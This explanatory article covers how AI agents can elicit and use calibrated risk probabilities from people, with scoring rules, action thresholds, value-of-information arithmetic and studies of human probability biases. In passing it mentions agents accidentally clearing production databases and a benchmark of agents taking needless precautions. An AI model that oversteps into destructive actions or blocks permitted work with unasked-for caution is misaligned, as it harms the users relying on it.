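# Eliciting calibrated risk judgments from people for AI systems to act on

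## What is a risk judgment, and what makes it calibrated?

A risk judgment is a person's estimate of how likely a specified harm is. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state such estimates, usually as probabilities or ranges. A person's judgments are calibrated when events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% probability should occur. Meteorologists and psychologists developed much of the theory in the twentieth century.

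Suppose an AI coding agent has to change the structure of a company's customer database, which is called a migration. If the agent runs the migration now and it goes wrong, the company loses customer records at a cost of $100,000. Waiting for a maintenance window removes that danger but costs $6,000 in delay. The case is invented but ordinary, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) gives clearing a production database as an example of the damage agents do by accident. The agent cannot tell how likely the loss is, but an engineer who knows the system might, so the agent asks her, "Is this migration risky?"

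### Four meanings of "risky"

If she answers yes, she could mean that the loss is likely, or that it is unlikely but would be terrible. She could also mean that she dislikes gambling with customer data at almost any odds, which is a fact about her risk attitude (how much risk she will bear for a given gain). Or she could mean that nobody may touch the production database without sign-off, which would hold even if the migration were perfectly safe.

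The agent needs probability and severity as separate inputs because they enter the decision at different points. In Bayesian decision theory, as *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets it out for doctors, the decision maker assigns a loss to every combination of action and true state, weights the losses by the probabilities of the states, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If an engineer raises her probability because the loss would be severe, the agent counts the severity twice when it multiplies her number by the $100,000 loss.

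Permission and responsibility are both separate from the risk calculation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, suggests that agents should proceed alone with low-risk actions, ask before risky ones, and never take certain others. Those last actions stay forbidden however small the probability of harm. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless precautions by coding agents, the agent decides how to treat each risk while it works, but the user who assigned the task remains responsible for the outcome.

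A question that asks only for the probability would be closer to "If I run the migration now, how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that we permanently lose any customer records?"

### Calibration and resolution

Suppose she answers 10%, and the migration runs without a problem. That would happen nine times in ten if she was right, and even more often if the true risk was 1%. A single outcome can hardly ever show that an answer was badly calibrated. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so measuring it requires collecting many answers and their outcomes.

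A person can also be perfectly calibrated and no help. If one migration in ten of this kind loses records, that frequency is the base rate, and an engineer who says 10% every time will be calibrated without having looked at a single migration. She lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) includes the opposite failure, a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. It has the highest possible resolution, because its answers separate the two kinds of case completely, but the worst possible calibration.

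Poor calibration is a less serious problem than poor resolution. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. For example, if a record of an engineer's answers shows that events she calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time, anyone using her judgments can read her 90% as 70%. That correction doesn't add any knowledge she lacked about which events are more likely.

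### The Brier score

The usual measure of both qualities together is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the answers by the probability stated. For each group *k*, let *p* be the stated probability, *f* the frequency with which the event happened, and *w* the group's share of all answers. Let *b* be the base rate over the whole set. Then:

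- reliability = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *b*)²
- uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

The term "reliability" is misleading because it measures error, so a calibrated person has a reliability of 0. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an interpretation that is easier to remember, based on replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated. Reliability is how much this correction improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate, and resolution is how much the corrected probabilities improve on that score.

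Suppose someone says 90% ten times and the event happens seven times. All ten answers fall in one group, with a stated probability of *p* = 0.9 and an observed frequency of *f* = 0.7, so reliability is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Resolution is 0 because identical answers don't distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score is therefore 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. Calculating the score directly gives the same result, since seven squared errors of 0.01 and three of 0.81 add up to 2.5, or 0.25 per answer.

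| Answers to the same ten cases | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five cases (all happen), 40% for the other five (two happen) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0% for the seven that happen, 100% for the three that do not | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

Saying 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so the person who said 90% did no better than someone who claimed to know nothing. But ten answers are too few to establish that she is miscalibrated. Someone whose 90% answers come true 90% of the time in the long run would still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of sets of ten. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more.

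In their own experiment, they asked 300 novices for the probability that an image of a white blood cell showed a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer, and told them that half the images did. In the first 100 trials, the three groups of participants averaged a reliability of about 0.065 and a resolution between 0.047 and 0.059, where 0.25 would have been perfect separation. Uncertainty was 0.25. These averages give a score slightly above 0.25, so the typical participant would have scored at least as well by typing 50% for every cell. The novices did have some knowledge, since they put about 70% of the cells on the correct side of 50%, but their scores suffered from over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their knowledge warranted.

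### Proper scoring rules

A score is a poor guide if people can improve theirs by saying something they do not believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier wanted a rule in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a rule is now called a proper scoring rule, and under it no other statement has a better expected score than one's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

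The Brier score passes this test, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the engineer believes the probability of loss is *q* and says *r*. By her own lights the loss happens with probability *q*, for a score of (1 − *r*)², and otherwise she scores *r*². Her expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *r* = *q*. If she believes the risk is 10%, she expects a score of 0.09 if she says 10% and 0.0964 if she says 2%.

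Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail to reward honest answers. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. An engineer who believes the risk is 10% then expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%. A company that scored its staff this way would be training them to report small risks as 0%.

When a proper scoring rule determines someone's pay, a risk-averse person may still not answer honestly. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay is 100 times one minus the squared error. The honest answer earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Answering 50% earns 75 for certain. A sufficiently cautious analyst will answer 50%, and the investor won't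 learn that the analyst thinks the project is likely to succeed.

One known remedy is to reward people with a chance to win a fixed prize. In a study by Hegeman and colleagues, participants could win a $4 bonus with a probability equal to one minus their Brier score. With only one prize to win or miss, even a cautious person wants the best chance of winning it. This remedy doesn't ensure that people put in effort, however. Liu and Saona stress that a scoring rule can make honesty optimal without giving people enough reason to find out more. An engineer who would need twenty minutes to check the backups may honestly report her initial guess.

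Few companies will pay engineers by Brier score, so whether a scoring rule is proper matters mostly to those who use scores to compare people or question formats. Under an improper rule, the best score may go to the person who most skilfully misreports what they believe.

### The action threshold

Running the migration now has an expected cost of *p* × $100,000, where *p* is the probability of losing the records. Waiting costs $6,000 whatever happens. The two costs are equal when *p* = 6,000/100,000, or 6%. The agent should wait if *p* is above this action threshold and run the migration if *p* is below it.

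Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and have used it since the 1960s to value forecasts. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) also considers a user with no forecast, who minimizes expected cost by always taking the precaution if the base rate is above the threshold and never taking it if the base rate is below. So if an engineer always states the base rate, a sensible agent will act as it would have without the engineer's judgment.

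The medical paper *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general formula that also allows for harm that remains after intervening. If waiting only halved the chance of losing the records, for instance, the agent's threshold would double to 12%. In the paper's own example, suspected ovarian cancer, detecting a cancer is valued at 16 times the harm of an unneeded operation, which puts the threshold at 1/17, again about 6%. On the same patients, the threshold that produced the fewest misclassifications was 31%, because counting errors treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad.

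An agent can make the same mistake by asking whether the migration will fail. An engineer who puts the chance at 30% can truthfully answer "probably not", and an agent that proceeds on that answer accepts an expected loss of $30,000 to save $6,000. The 6% threshold assumes that the company cares only about average cost. A risk-averse company would set it lower.

The formula also assumes that the probability is right. Suppose the engineer says 2% when the right answer is 10%. The agent compares an expected loss of $2,000 with the $6,000 delay and runs the migration. The true expected loss is $10,000, so her answer costs the company $4,000 more on average than waiting would have. If she had said 40%, her error would have been much larger, but the agent would have correctly waited. Yet 40% has the worse expected Brier score. It scores 0.09 higher than the right answer would, while 2% scores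 only 0.0064 higher. An average score over many questions can therefore be good even when small errors near the threshold lead the agent to make wrong decisions.

Two sources can also be equally well calibrated and have equal resolution, yet differ in how useful they are for a decision. Hegeman and colleagues construct two perfectly calibrated sources with the same resolution. One gives 0% in a sixth of cases, 100% in another sixth and 50% in the rest, while the other always gives about 21% or 79%. Suppose an agent uses them to decide whether to proceed with migrations, with a risk threshold of 6%. The second source never gives an answer low enough for the agent to proceed, so the agent always waits, as it would without the source. With the first, the agent proceeds with one migration in six, which saves $1,000 per decision on average compared with always waiting.

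### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on how well people supply such numbers to AI systems comes from three settings, which differ in what can be scored. In the first, agents ask their users, as in the migration example. These agents mostly ask for approval, so studies usually measure how often users' approvals are good or bad. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, describes a test of permission requests from the company's coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The testers didn't state probabilities, so we can't tell from this figure whether they misjudged the danger or never considered it.

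The second group is people who label training data. Researchers often have a trusted answer for every item, so they can compute everything in the table above. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment with medical images in which combining labelers' stated probabilities produced better labels than combining their yes-or-no answers when the condition was rare.

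In the third setting, experts supply numbers to risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses expert estimates to translate a language model's test performance into the parameters of a risk scenario, and cites precedent for this step in the nuclear power industry. For a single ransomware scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required each expert to give 50 estimates, each with an uncertainty range and a written rationale. Many of these estimates can't soon be checked against an outcome, so the experts can often be scored only on their answers to other questions.

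## When is a person's judgment of risk worth asking for?

An agent should ask a person about a risk only if her answer could improve its decision. That condition has become hard to meet for questions that anyone could research, because the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones.

### AI and human forecasters

The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence that either is more accurate.

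Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a similar contest between AI bots and its own professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Chance would usually produce a gap at least that large between equally good teams (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the gap is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 50%, a gap of 0.26 points means the bots gave it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which would put the bots at 41%. In the latest round, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

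Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast* (2026). It pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the forecasters hardly updated them and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself listed the age of the human data as a caveat, and it planned a new round for the fall of 2026. The Metaculus contest is less open to these objections. In its spring 2026 round, the professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same months and could discuss them with each other, while Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The professionals won that round by 1.25 points, a similarly insignificant margin.

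Good Judgment's other main objection concerns market prices. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and for each of these, forecasters see a market price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and, after correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the contest was not unfair to them. But when ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading systems, did not see the price, they scored only 51.5 on its index, where answering 50% every time scores 50.

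This matters for the migration because there is no market on whether one company will lose its customer records. The agent also needs a conditional forecast, the probability of loss if it runs the migration now. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. But he reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters on such questions.

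People and machines are both weak at forecasting AI progress, and those forecasts feed into models of AI risk. In the summer of 2026, top human and machine forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and by November it had solved one.

### What a person can add

The engineer's advantage over the agent probably comes from what she knows about the situation rather than from general forecasting skill. She may know local facts that nobody recorded where the agent can find them, for example that last night's backup failed and the alert went only to her phone. She may also know of a constraint that nobody stated, for example that support staff edit customer records all night and those edits must be kept. A migration at midnight would probably destroy some of them. Either kind of knowledge should change the agent's estimate of the probability of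 loss.

She can also say what the company values and what she will authorise, but neither is evidence about the probability. If she explains that a delay would cost $12,000 instead of $6,000, the action threshold rises from 6% to 12%, but the risk stays the same. If she approves the migration without checking the backup, the agent has permission to run it but no new evidence about whether it will go wrong.

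*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has separate message types for different requests. A person answers a request for permission with "allow" or "deny", a request for clarification by choosing between options, and a request for missing information with data such as a file. There is no separate type for a probability, so an agent that needs one has to ask for it as data and should not infer a low probability from "allow".

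### The value of information

How much an answer is worth depends on what the agent would do without it. Decision theorists defined the value of information in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. Stated in costs, it is

value of information = expected cost of the best action now − expected cost of the best action after hearing the answer.

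The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and any delay.

Suppose the agent puts the risk of losing the records at 5%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the latest backup has failed, and the engineer knows whether it has. The agent gives that possibility a probability of 0.1. The risk is 41% if the backup has failed and 1% if it hasn't, so the average is 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%.

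| What the agent knows | Risk of loss | Expected cost of running now | Cost of waiting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the backup | 5% | $5,000 | $6,000 | Run |
| The backup works (probability 0.9) | 1% | $1,000 | $6,000 | Run |
| The backup has failed (probability 0.1) | 41% | $41,000 | $6,000 | Wait |

If the agent doesn't ask, it runs the migration at an expected cost of $5,000. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it runs the migration nine times in ten and waits otherwise, for an expected cost of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $6,000 = $1,500. Asking is therefore worth up to $3,500, far more than a few minutes of an engineer's time costs.

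Suppose the agent could instead ask a question whose answer would move its estimate to either 3% or 5.5%. Both are below the 6% threshold, so the agent would run the migration either way, and the answer would be worth nothing even though it would reduce the agent's uncertainty.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make the same criticism of agents that ask questions until their uncertainty is low enough. They built an agent that estimates the value of each question and tested it on household tasks with a simulated user. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, on ambiguous questions, the user could easily correct the agent's answer afterwards, and the agent often found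 no advantage in asking first. A company can't recover lost customer records by correcting the agent afterwards, so the agent needs the engineer's knowledge before it acts.

Timing matters for reversible work too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat asking a question mid-task as a value-of-information problem, in which the agent weighs the benefit of an answer against the interruption and delay. How disruptive the question is depends partly on when the agent asks it.

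### Several agents and one person

So far the engineer has had only one agent to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search the records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, interruptions and answers, and the aim is to minimize the total.

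Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. Let *p* be the initial probability that the records contain the information, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the next search a chance of success of

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance starts at 30%. It falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four.

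For an agent with no other work left, the best policy consists of two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when it should send its question, and the other when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. Let *w* be the cost of one period of delay, *η* the cost of the person's time for an answer, *a* the chance that she is available in a given period and *c* the cost of a search. An agent whose question is waiting should search whenever the person is away and

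*q*(*k*)(*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

A successful search saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. Success then saves 3, so searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 3.3%, and the agent stops searching after five failures. The cost of the interruption determines when the agent should ask. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should search once before asking if the cost is 3, and three times if the cost is 8.

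An agent may have reason to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time from it. An idle agent loses the time it spends waiting, so it may as well search first. In another example, when the agent follows the best policy for its workload, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent that rarely asks questions is therefore not necessarily using people's time well.

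Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no priority score based only on each question's own task always gives the best order for answering them. In their example, the person is always available, and a single search settles whether the records contain the answer. Task A has a penalty of 4 per period of delay and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B has a penalty of 1 and a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total penalty of 6.10 instead of 6.135. Adding task C, which has a penalty of 0.5 per period and can get its answer only from the person, reverses the order even though A and B are unchanged. Answering B first now gives an expected total penalty of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While she answers B, A's search will probably succeed, leaving her free for C. If she answered A first, B's search would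 probably fail, and both B and C would need her afterwards.

Finding the optimum takes too long when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues' approximation solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, then uses the pairs to estimate how much tasks delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

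Coordination between the agents accounts for little of that saving. The coordinated policy saved only 1.1% relative to one in which each agent weighs searching against asking but ignores the other agents. In simulations with 48 tasks, the difference grew to 12%. Someone who supervises three or four agents can thus get most of the benefit from agents that make this choice independently.

Wang and colleagues also ran their policies with language-model agents that chose suppliers, four tasks at a time. The coordinated policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with always asking in the setting where the person was always available and searches were expensive.

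### When the person may be wrong

In that test, a script played the person and always gave the correct answer, as the model assumes. The model also assumes that the agent can't act on a guess. Neither assumption holds for the migration, because the engineer may be mistaken about the backup and the agent can run the migration without asking.

Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not the backup works. If the agent follows her answer, its expected cost is $1,500 + $8,000 × *e*. With an error rate of 10%, asking is still worth $2,700. At about 44%, asking is worth nothing, and a sensible agent would ignore her. An agent that assumes she is always right would follow her even if she answered by tossing a coin, and its expected cost would then be $5,500, which is $500 more than if it had never asked.

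People may also err mostly in one direction. If the engineer never raises a false alarm but notices only some failed backups, asking is worth $3,500 multiplied by the share she notices. If she noticed them only as often as the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command (13.6%), asking would be worth $476. Her rate could be far higher, because an engineer answering a direct question about her own system is in a very different position from paid testers clicking through permission requests. Still, an agent that assumes she is accurate could overestimate the value of asking several times over.

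Wang and colleagues' search rule can account for wrong answers by treating their expected damage as an extra charge for each answer. If one answer in ten is wrong and each error does damage of 20, the extra charge is 2. In the example where the agent gave up after five failed searches, it should now give up after six. This assumes that whatever it finds in the records is correct, which would not be true if the records were out of date.

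### Simpler rules for asking

Many agents follow rules that don't require this arithmetic. Liang and colleagues propose a protocol in which an agent contacts a person when it is stuck, when its next action is irreversible, or when its confidence in that action falls below a threshold.

A confidence threshold does not account for what is at stake. With the threshold of 0.8 in their example, an agent that is 95% sure the migration is safe would go ahead without asking and miss an answer worth up to $3,500. But it would interrupt the engineer to ask which of two file names is right if it thought them equally likely.

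Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information rule with confidence thresholds in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test that mixed guessing an animal with diagnosing a disease, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With a small penalty per question, the rule scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. These experiments were mostly about what a user wants or which answer is correct, and the people answering did not have to judge probabilities, so the results support the method more than they support asking people about risk.

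Asking a person before every irreversible action would have caught the migration. But the agent would also ask when it already knows that the backup works and the remaining risk is 1%, and the answer would then be worth nothing. Needless questions do further harm if people stop reading them carefully.

The rule still has two advantages. Some irreversible actions need authorisation however small the risk, so the agent has to contact someone anyway. The rule also works when the agent is overconfident. In the migration example, the value of asking is $35,000 times the probability that the backup has failed. An agent that wrongly puts this probability at 0.1% instead of 10% will value the answer at $35 instead of $3,500, and may decide not to ask the engineer. More thinking may not fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their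 reasoning effort increased, and were poor at judging when another question would help. When a mistake could destroy a customer database, it is sensible to require the agent to ask, even if its own calculation favours going ahead.

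## How well do people judge probabilities, and can they be trained?

An engineer who knows everything relevant about a migration can still estimate its risk poorly. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers they could check. The main errors appear across many question wordings, although wording affects their size.

### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give a range for an unknown quantity, they usually make it too narrow. In the classic experiment, described in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard had people choose a low and a high value for each quantity. The truth was supposed to have a 25% chance of being below the low value and a 25% chance of being above the high one, so half the true values should have fallen inside the ranges, but only about a third did.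 When students gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth still fell outside 42% of the time instead of 2%. In later experiments, 90% ranges have typically contained the truth only 30% to 60% of the time.

Some critics doubt that these results show overconfidence. A range from zero to infinity is always right but useless, so anyone who gives a range has to trade accuracy against informativeness, and most experiments don't tell participants how. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that paying people for calibration would not solve this. Someone asked for ten 90% ranges could be perfectly calibrated by making nine of them infinite and the tenth absurd. Statisticians do have a proper scoring rule for ranges. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside. But few of the classic studies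 used anything like it, so some of their participants may have chosen to give more informative ranges even though they would be wrong more often.

An agent that takes a 90% range at face value will be wrong too often, whichever explanation is right. It also can't correct for this by widening every range by the same factor. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that telling people to spread out their ranges is not enough, because the error varies a lot between questions and between people.

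### Over-extremity

People are also overconfident when they state the probability that something is true. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that their answers were right. People who gave odds of a million to one were wrong as much as 10% of the time.

In the largest recent study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at military colleges, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about international affairs was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered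 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their estimates were too extreme, which hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. Results were similar for officials who answered in words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

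If the engineer were as over-extreme as these officials, the true risk of losing the records would probably be above the 6% action threshold even if she answered 0%, so the agent could never proceed based on her answer. This comparison is pessimistic, because the officials were giving quick answers to a survey on many subjects, while she would be answering about a system she works on.

### Is overconfidence an artefact?

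Researchers who write quiz questions may favor those with surprising answers, which make people look overconfident. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting tested this by drawing German cities at random and asking people which of two had more inhabitants. They were right 72% of the time, and their average confidence was 71%. On an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions, the same people were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%.

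Griffin and Tversky replied a year later with a study that used randomly chosen pairs of American states. Asked which state had more inhabitants, people were right about 68% of the time and about 75% confident. Asked which had the better high-school graduation rate, they were right half the time and about 66% confident. So people can be overconfident even when questions are selected at random, and in this study they were more overconfident on the harder topic. But hard questions don't always produce much overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed tournaments whose organisers had chosen questions for their difficulty, and found that forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Those forecasters had days or months to look things up.

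Another objection is that random error can make people look overconfident. Suppose an engineer's cases have true risks of 30%, 50% and 70%, equally often. She senses each risk correctly, but the number she types is right only half the time. A quarter of the time it is 20 points too high, and a quarter of the time it is 20 points too low. Her errors cancel out on average, and she has no tendency to exaggerate. Yet whenever she says 90%, the true risk is 70%, because only a 70% case can produce that answer. Likewise, whenever she says 10%, the true risk is 30%. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that this regression effect can account for some of the overconfidence in published data.

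An agent sees only the stated number, so it should read her 90% as 70% in either case. The remedy, however, depends more on the cause. Averaging several answers will reduce random error but not a shared tendency to exaggerate. An agent that follows a sensible rule for asking will mostly send people the cases it could not settle itself, so its questions will be harder than a random sample. This makes the argument about question selection less reassuring.

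### Neglect of base rates

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked for the probability that each man was an engineer. One group read that the sketches came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Their average answers were 50% and 55%. By Bayes' rule, a sketch that justifies 50% in the first set has to favor engineers by 7 to 3, which would make the probability 84% in the second. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, people in both groups said 50%, though they used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch.

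Doctors make the same error. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the chance of disease is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%. When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 doctors and students got it right, and the most common answer was again 95%.

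Critics have shown that people don't always ignore base rates. In a 1988 study by Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, participants drew the sketches from an urn themselves, so they could see that the sampling was random, and their answers came much closer to Bayes' rule. Stating the medical problem as counts of people also helps.

Professional analysts can neglect base rates even on very important questions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the 2002 American intelligence reports that presented it as highly probable that Iraq had programs for weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. Analysts may have had good reasons to estimate a much higher probability for Iraq, but Chang and colleagues found no record that they had considered any base rate. An engineer would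 make the same mistake by studying the migration script closely without asking how many similar migrations have lost data.

### Judging frequency by ease of recall

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In 1973 they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K in third place, such as "make". In another experiment, people heard a list of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous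 names.

In the best-known study on risk itself, published in 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. They judged accidents to be about as deadly as disease, though disease killed roughly 15 times as many people at the time.

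Both results have weaknesses. The five consonants in the letter experiment were exceptions, since most English consonants are more common in first place. People who followed that general rule would have got them wrong. In 1998 Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider set of letters and found that ease of recall did not explain the answers well. In the study of deaths, people generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which random error would produce without any effect of memory. The famous-names experiment is harder to explain away, because both kinds of list were nearly balanced.

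A related bias is that people seem to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they are asked to judge. Friedman asked some officials for the chances that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others the reverse. Over 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110% rather than 100%. This may be because people can more easily imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or because they tend to agree with whatever they read. On this evidence, engineers would tend to overstate the risk of a migration slightly if asked how likely it is to lose data, and understate it if asked how likely it is to be safe.

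### Missing rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people missed rare targets because, after answering "no" hundreds of times, they pressed the button too fast. When searchers could take back their last answer, they no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let searchers correct their answers, but used harder images that resembled airport baggage scans, and searchers still missed many of the rare targets. Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe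 (2013) added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a batch in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

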